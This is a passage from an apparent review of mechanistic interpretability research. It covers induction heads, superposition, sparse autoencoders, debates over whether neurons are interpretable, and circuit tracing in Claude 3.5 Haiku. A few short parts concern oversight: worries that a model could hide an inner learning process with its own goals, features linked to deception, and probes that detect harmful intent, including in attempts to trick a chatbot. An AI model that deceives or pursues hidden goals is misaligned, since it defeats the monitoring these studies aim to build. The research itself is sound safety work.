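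The team's best evidence came from ablation, which means removing part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but the team could not be sure how much, because attention and MLP layers might produce some of the effect jointly. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models.

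The fourth argument consisted of three examples of induction heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. One copied text word for word. Another attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. A third picked up an invented rule in which, for example, a month and an animal got the label 0 and a colour and a fruit got the label 3. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier labels of the correct category, compared with around 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over all earlier labels. All three heads also met the definition based on random sequences. These chosen examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a model's in-context learning such heads account for.

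The last two arguments relied more on reasoning than on new measurements. The first was that a head that looks up what happened last time should help more as the text gets longer, so the known mechanism ought to produce in-context learning. The same mechanism could plausibly work on abstract features as well as on tokens. The second was that large and small models looked alike on every measurement, so the simplest assumption was that they worked alike.

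Olsson and colleagues rated each argument themselves. In each cell of the table below, the first rating is for the claim that induction heads do some of the in-context learning, and the second is for the claim that they do most of it.

| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
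| Changed architecture | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Ablation | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | No evidence |
| Examples of abstract matching | No evidence | No evidence | Shows it is plausible |
| Known mechanism | Strong / weak | Strong / none | Medium / none |
| Similarity of small and large models | No evidence | No evidence | By analogy only |
| Overall | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Medium / medium |

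These ratings are candid, but "medium" seems generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That rating is based on induction heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improves, and the team itself said a common cause could explain both.

The paper also describes a puzzle that points to a problem with the score. After the sudden change, every model had about the same score, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted text better throughout, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens. Because the score barely distinguishes a toy model from a fairly large one, it probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning.

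The team linked the work to safety in two ways. Dangerous abilities might appear suddenly during training, and the formation of induction heads was a sudden change that researchers could examine in detail. Some safety researchers also worried that in-context learning might hide something like a second learning process, with goals of its own, inside the model. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this, and in small models the main mechanism was a simple kind of copying. This was reassuring about small models, but it applied to large ones only to the extent that the hypothesis held for them.

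### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

By February 2023 several groups had reproduced the basic findings about induction heads. The broader hypothesis received less support. In 2023 and 2024 two other groups described function vectors, compact representations of a task that certain attention heads produce when they process worked examples. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for a task, such as naming capital cities. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, insert the average output, and check whether the model then answers correctly.

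*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 openly available models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning far more than removing induction heads. Because some heads score fairly high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, this time keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing randomly chosen heads.

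The 2022 score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues had therefore measured something real, but not the ability that most researchers cared about. The few-shot results also count against their argument from similarity, because the two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model and the difference between them grew with size.

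Induction heads might still matter indirectly. They formed after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that induction heads formed first in models with different designs. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

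Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the role of copying by training two models of a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they ignored the error on any token that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal and most of the incentive to form induction heads. After 5,000 steps, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal one. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

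The altered model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying from the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers also kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. It learned to do this without any sudden change during training. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the 2022 score using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden jump disappeared from the normal model as well. The abrupt change therefore seems to mark when models learn to copy, not when in-context learning in general begins.

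The experiment's main results come from a single training run of each model, and accuracy was low in both. The altered model also still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker, and a small amount of copying might be enough to get the other mechanism started. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning depends on the burst of induction heads seen in normal training.

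The looser version of the hypothesis has fared better, in a modified form. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found two kinds of induction head in four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. One kind copies single tokens, while the other copies whole words or names by attending to their last token and matters for translation and finding synonyms. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads in Meta's Llama 2 and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased it instead. After a similar change, Llama 3 rewrote a loop of computer code in a different style without changing what the code did.

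So large models do contain heads that match by meaning, as Olsson and colleagues had proposed. But Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between these heads and the ones that copy tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues had stressed in 2022 that a single head could do both. The separation was less clear in Pythia, one of the four models.

Induction heads remain essential for tasks close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial sequences that models had to learn to predict from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

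The account of how induction heads work has held up, but the claim that they explain most in-context learning has not, at least in the sense of learning from examples. The history also bears on Anthropic's argument that it needed its own large models, because anyone with modest computing power could have trained the two-layer models behind its most secure result. Anthropic had models of up to 13 billion parameters but published no ablations on them. University researchers later settled much of the question about in-context learning using smaller models that anyone could download. Anthropic mainly contributed the framework and the researchers' time.

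### The missing MLP layers

MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The 2021 framework could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads work together with MLP layers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in some small open models, removing the strongest induction head clearly damaged copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model, but cautions that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

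Path expansion works in attention-only models because, once the attention weights are fixed, everything in them is multiplication and addition. It fails at MLP layers because each neuron applies a curved function to its input, so researchers can't multiply the weights on either side of it into a single table. Elhage and colleagues thought researchers would have to go back to the Clarity team's method of starting with individual neurons. But they struggled to find neurons they could interpret, and suspected that superposition was the cause. The main exceptions were neurons very early in the model, many of which responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

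In a July 2025 note published by Anthropic, Olah returned to the framework after the company had developed ways to extract features from superposition. He described each head by what it does to a feature X, which may be a token or something more abstract. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), meaning "the token before this one was X". An induction head at a token with feature X attends to a position with prev(X). If the token there has feature Y, the head writes say(Y), which pushes the model to output Y. Olah reported no new experiment, but he explained why the team's original test for copying worked in small models, where individual tokens are a reasonable substitute for features.

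## Superposition and the search for clean features

Interpretable neurons remained hard to find in the MLP layers of language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in large models a neuron rarely seemed to correspond to a clean feature.

The leading explanation was still superposition, the idea that features overlap, which Olah and his colleagues had proposed in 2020. Text has an enormous number of possible features, and almost all of them are absent at any given moment. A recipe doesn't involve the Israeli parliament, DNA sequences or tax law. A network that gave each feature its own neuron would leave most of its neurons idle, so it may do better to let features share neurons, as long as the ones that share rarely occur together. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated features.

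### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real language model, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained tiny networks on features they had invented. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

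$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, like the neurons in InceptionV1. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

where the importance I_i determines how much an error on feature i costs.

In one experiment, the network had to store 20 features in five numbers. When all the features were always active, it stored the five most important ones in separate directions and discarded the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by using overlapping directions. A network without the ReLU stored only five, however rare the features were.

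### Two features stored as opposites

The simplest case has two equally important features and one number to store them in. If the weights are 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, with no constants, the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8. The network outputs 0.8 for the first feature, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 for the second into zero, so both values are correct. If only the second is active, at 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the network again recovers both correctly. But if both are active at these strengths, then h is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0. Each value is off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 0.5.

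The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected losses are

$$L_{\text{one}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad L_{\text{opposites}} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

| Chance that each feature is active | Loss from storing one feature | Loss from storing both as opposites |
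|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The advantage grows quickly as features become rarer, because errors occur only when both are active, and the chance of that falls with the square of p. The ReLU is essential because without it, a first feature of 0.8 would always produce a false reading of −0.8 for the second.

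Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of sparsities and importances. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, storing both features with opposite signs, and storing only the extra feature. These switches occurred roughly where the mathematics predicted.

Larger networks arranged their features in regular shapes. When a network had two numbers to represent five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed a pentagon. A fully active feature then makes each of its two neighbours look about 31% active, and adding a small negative constant removes much of this false signal. The researchers also trained networks that computed absolute values while their features overlapped, so superposition can affect computation as well as storage. They proposed that real networks might be noisy simulations of much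 larger networks in which each neuron has one meaning.

This proved that superposition can occur in a neural network and explained when it helps. But the researchers had built in the conditions that favour it, with more features than the network had room for and most of them rarely active. They wrote that it was very unclear how much would generalise to real networks, and that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true".

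### Sparse autoencoders

With SoLU, Anthropic tried to train models whose features don't overlap in this way. The design made more neurons interpretable, but the researchers suspected it also made other features harder to find. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes how these other features might have a large effect only when no clean feature was active. An auditor who read only the clean neurons would miss them.

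Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) separate the features after training instead. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a vector of activations x from the model and computes a strength for every feature on a long list. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

$$f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot x + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

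Here e_i is the pattern of activations that feature i looks for, d_i is the feature's direction, with a length of 1, and c_i and b are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the SAE tends to represent each vector with only a few. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The features come without labels, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means, usually by reading the passages that activate it.

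The penalty also weakens the features, by an amount that depends on λ. Suppose a single feature is present with a true strength of 2, and λ is 0.4. If the SAE assigns the feature a strength of f, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest when f is 1.8, 10% below the true strength. With this λ, the SAE assigns a strength of zero to any feature with a true strength below 0.2.

An SAE is built to represent each vector as a combination of a few directions from a fixed list, so it will produce such a list whether or not the model computes with those directions. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the model uses these features.

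### *Towards Monosemanticity*

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Most of their analysis used an SAE with 4,096 features, eight for each neuron. Many of the features had obvious meanings, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits.

An annotator rated samples of neurons and features without knowing which were which. The rubric went up to 14 and covered, among other things, how confident the annotator was in an explanation and how consistently it fitted the examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. The researchers considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable.

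The difference was large, and the samples included weak activations as well as strong ones, which made it harder to get a high score by choosing convincing examples. But the ratings measure how easily a person can describe a feature, not whether the model uses it. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can get similar average scores on common automated tests of interpretability. The researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction to check how much of the layer's contribution the features captured. The model kept about 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides.

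The number of features for a single concept also depended on the size of the SAE. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, while the SAE with 4,096 had three, for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. If features keep splitting as SAEs get larger, an SAE may describe the model at a chosen level of detail rather than recover a fixed set of parts. That description is still useful, but an auditor can't easily tell when the list of features is complete.

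### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

A one-layer model has few of the abilities that concern safety researchers. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

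Many of the features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and several other languages, and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Others responded to flattery, deception or errors in computer code. The team cautioned that finding a feature related to deception did not mean that the model was deceptive.

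To test whether the bridge feature affected behaviour, the team fixed it at ten times its highest normal value while the model was running. Claude then described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic briefly released this version to the public. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, anyone who had played with it already had some intuition for what SAE features can do.

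This is better evidence than a description of what activates the feature, because it shows that changing the feature has the expected effect. But ten times the normal maximum is well outside the model's usual range, and pushing that hard along a direction can change what a model writes about without showing how the model uses that direction in ordinary text.

The SAEs also left a lot out. Their reconstructions failed to account for up to 35% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active on a large sample of text, leaving roughly 12 million active features. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

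Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that researchers' usual measures hid how serious such losses were. Inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires SAEs in several layers at once, which could degrade predictions further. Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's work on GPT-4's features, basically agreed. He added that researchers should measure progress both on these losses and on whether people can explain when each feature is active.

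Anthropic's own researchers recognised most of these problems. In a July 2024 Anthropic note, Olah listed five hurdles that remained after the progress on superposition. They included features that SAEs miss and features spread across several layers.

### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Reconstruction error matters less if the features are good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post testing this, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had worked on Anthropic's first transformer paper.

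The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot from the model's activations. The obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It learns one direction w and computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

A high score means the request is probably harmful. A probe needs labels but no list of features, and is very cheap to train.

The team trained both kinds of detector on one set of requests, then tested them on similar requests and on unfamiliar ones, including attempts to trick the model into helping. The SAE might have done better on unfamiliar requests because a feature for harmful intent would apply to new situations, while a probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

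The results were the opposite. Linear probes were nearly perfect on both tests. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on similar requests but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on more conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded some information the task required.

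Researchers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, have seen similar results. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two members of the company, mention that SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

The main reply is that the comparison used SAEs for the wrong job. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that a probe will usually work better when researchers already know what they want to detect and have examples of it. Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate concepts that nobody has labelled, which matters in an audit because the auditor may not know what is wrong.

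This distinction is fair, and it narrows DeepMind's conclusion without refuting it. It is also a reason to expect less from SAEs. Anthropic had hoped for a white-box check that could detect deception, but features that generalise worse than a simple classifier are a weak basis for a reliable detector. They would instead be useful for generating leads that researchers then confirm in other ways.

### Cammarata's case that the neurons were clean

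DeepMind's results raised doubts about the remedy for superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the diagnosis was also wrong and that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1.

He began with neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a report on the essay, he found that the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Foxes' faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it. He had improved the visualization method so that the optimized images stayed closer to real ones, and looked at what most suppressed the neuron as well as what most activated it. The foxes and flames are good evidence for the V shape, because nobody would predict them from cats and cars alone. It is less clear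 how a V shape would explain the cats' legs that also appeared in the 2017 visualizations.

Cammarata then re-examined the car circuit, in which a car signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that these neurons actually detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the old visualizations drifted towards dogs. Superposition would also require later neurons to recover the car signal from this combination of neurons, but Cammarata found none that did. As far as he knew, nobody had published another circuit of the kind he and Olah had described in 2020.

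Others had suggested that this kind of mistake was possible. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined a researcher who knew little physics studying a direction that tracked entropy. The direction would respond both to heat and to two gases mixing, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is that a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related things, as a branch grows smaller branches. He calls this recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who hasn't followed the neuron's development would see no obvious connection between the examples that activate it.

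He also reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network to see how it would work with too few neurons. All ten remained interpretable but covered broader categories. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about ten neurons for curves at particular angles.

This result counts against the idea that networks always pack unrelated features together when they lack space. But the toy models predict packing only when features are rare, and simple shapes are common in photographs. The curve neuron the Clarity team studied was active in 11% of cases. If all 480 features were that common, about 53 would be active at once, far too many for ten neurons to store without severe interference. Features of language are often much rarer, so a language model would have been a better test.

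### Neurons in current language models

For language models, Cammarata relied on AI agents, which could read a neuron's activations, propose an explanation, trace the neuron's connections and design experiments to test it. In current language models, a neuron can do something different on the positive and negative sides of its activation, which are called poles. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

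Anthropic's median neuron had scored 0 three years earlier, but the two results are hard to compare. Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny model and rated weak activations as well as strong ones, while the 90% depends on where researchers set the threshold. Cammarata said the figure was only a rough guide. He wrote that including weaker activations usually adds related topics, such as other voyages and steam engines for a *Titanic* neuron. The count also depends on what researchers consider a single job. Those who accept "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job with an offshoot will find far fewer polysemantic neurons than those who don't.

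Testing what explanations predict avoids some of this problem. An agent used existing explanations of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new passages that should activate each neuron and similar ones that should not. DeepTech深科技 reports that, among explanations the team could evaluate, 76% of the passages meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those meant not to.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for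 example, also had a rare role involving tornadoes.

Using written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They also acknowledged that some neurons really are polysemantic.

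These results are strong evidence that the largest activations in MLP layers are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023. They don't rule out superposition, and they provide less evidence about weak activations and combinations of neurons.

### Responses to the essay

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays three responses from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question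 how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% estimate. Even if researchers could interpret a million neurons in a model, they would still need to explain how those neurons work together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this problem in 23 open models, using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looked less sparse once inneratom-ai counted an expert that their test had left untouched. This doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons have clear meanings. It does mean that an auditor of a large model would need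 a way to summarise hundreds of thousands of neurons per token.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offered a way to reconcile the two positions. She expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and the stream needs compression much more. The 2021 work on transformers had similarly noted that far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If she is right, Cammarata's results and Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet partly concern different things. Researchers would still need a way to find features in the stream, since it has no neurons to read.

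The closest thing to a response from Anthropic came in November, when Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published two posts on the company's Alignment Science blog. Dunlap works at Anthropic, and Shone did the work through its fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap largely supported the return to neurons, although they don't necessarily speak for Anthropic's interpretability team.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", though it would seem clearly polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1%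 of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that many neurons only seem to mix unrelated concepts, though a neuron that adds one concept at a time could still add different ones on different occasions.

The other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and detected harmful text better than keyword searches did. But they usually detected it less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same weakness that DeepMind had found in SAEs. Using neurons avoids having to train an SAE and avoids its reconstruction error, but clearer units have not yet produced a better detector for a known kind of harm.

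## Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Even a complete list of clear features or neurons would not explain how a model combines them to reach an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on that problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it. Their most important results concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

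These papers are the closest the programme has come to its original aim in a commercial model. As with the car detector in InceptionV1, the researchers identified features, read the connections between them and predicted what would happen if they changed one. But each new diagram covers only a single prompt, whereas the car circuit applies to any picture.

### Building an attribution graph

A transcoder works around the problem that kept the 2021 framework from explaining MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few active features, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstruct the activations it receives. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace connections from one feature to the next.

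Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

$$a^{\ell} = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

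JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

Letting features write to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but if the real model passes the information along step by step, the diagram doesn't show it.

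The attention layers stay in place. As in the 2021 work, the team records the attention weights on the prompt and holds them fixed. It does the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream.

The transcoder's predictions are never exact, so the team adds the missing part back as an error term at each layer and token. This produces the local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as Haiku on the prompt being studied. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two systems work the same way.

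With attention and errors fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The influence of a feature s on a later feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the total weight w of the paths between them, and the influences add up to the input h of feature t:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph shows the influences that lead from the tokens of the prompt to the model's output. Suppose features for Texas contribute 3 to a feature that pushes the model to output "Austin", features for capitals contribute 2, and an error term contributes 1. Half of the total input of 6 then comes from the Texas features. Nothing feeds into the error term, so a sixth of the input is unexplained.

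Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the team rescales the influences on each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and collects them in a matrix M. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so edges of 0.5 and 0.4 make a path of 0.2. Adding up paths of every length gives

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The team keeps the nodes and edges with the most total influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

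The graph describes the replacement model, so what it implies about Haiku is a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed a group of features in the real model, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values, and compared the effects with the graph. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. Some of the agreement about how features affect each other is automatic because the procedure blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so changes in the model's final output are the best evidence.

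### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the link between the two cities, or it could have identified the state first. The graph contains a path through the state:

1. The token "Dallas" activates features for the city, which activate features for Texas.

2. The token "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that push the model to name one. The team labelled these "say a capital".

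3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features.

4. The "say Austin" features raise the logit of "Austin".

The graph also contains a shortcut from the Dallas features directly to the Austin ones, so the two explanations are both partly right.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku output other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features instead led Haiku to output words that were not capitals.

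The most convincing test changed the middle step. The team made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. It then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer, so Haiku must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The team could substitute other places too, though some that were not American states needed stronger activation.

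This is much better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration of 2024, in which amplifying one feature very strongly changed what Claude talked about. But it does not measure how much of the original answer came through the Texas step and how much through the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce one token at a time, so a model could write verse by improvising each line until the last word, then choosing one that rhymes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team set out to show that Haiku did this. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku's second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit".

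The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated them. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When the team added a feature for "green", Haiku wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The same changes at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

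The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed that part of the line.

To test whether this worked beyond one poem, the team added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This shows that such features can direct a whole line, but not how often Haiku uses them without intervention. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

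### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

The intermediate "6 plus 9" feature, which the team called a lookup table feature, is necessary for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing f(x, y) for the input when the numbers are x and y,

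$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore cannot detect all sums of 5 and nothing else, so the model first has to recognise particular pairs.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

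The feature also works outside arithmetic problems, which is a better sign that it does addition. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

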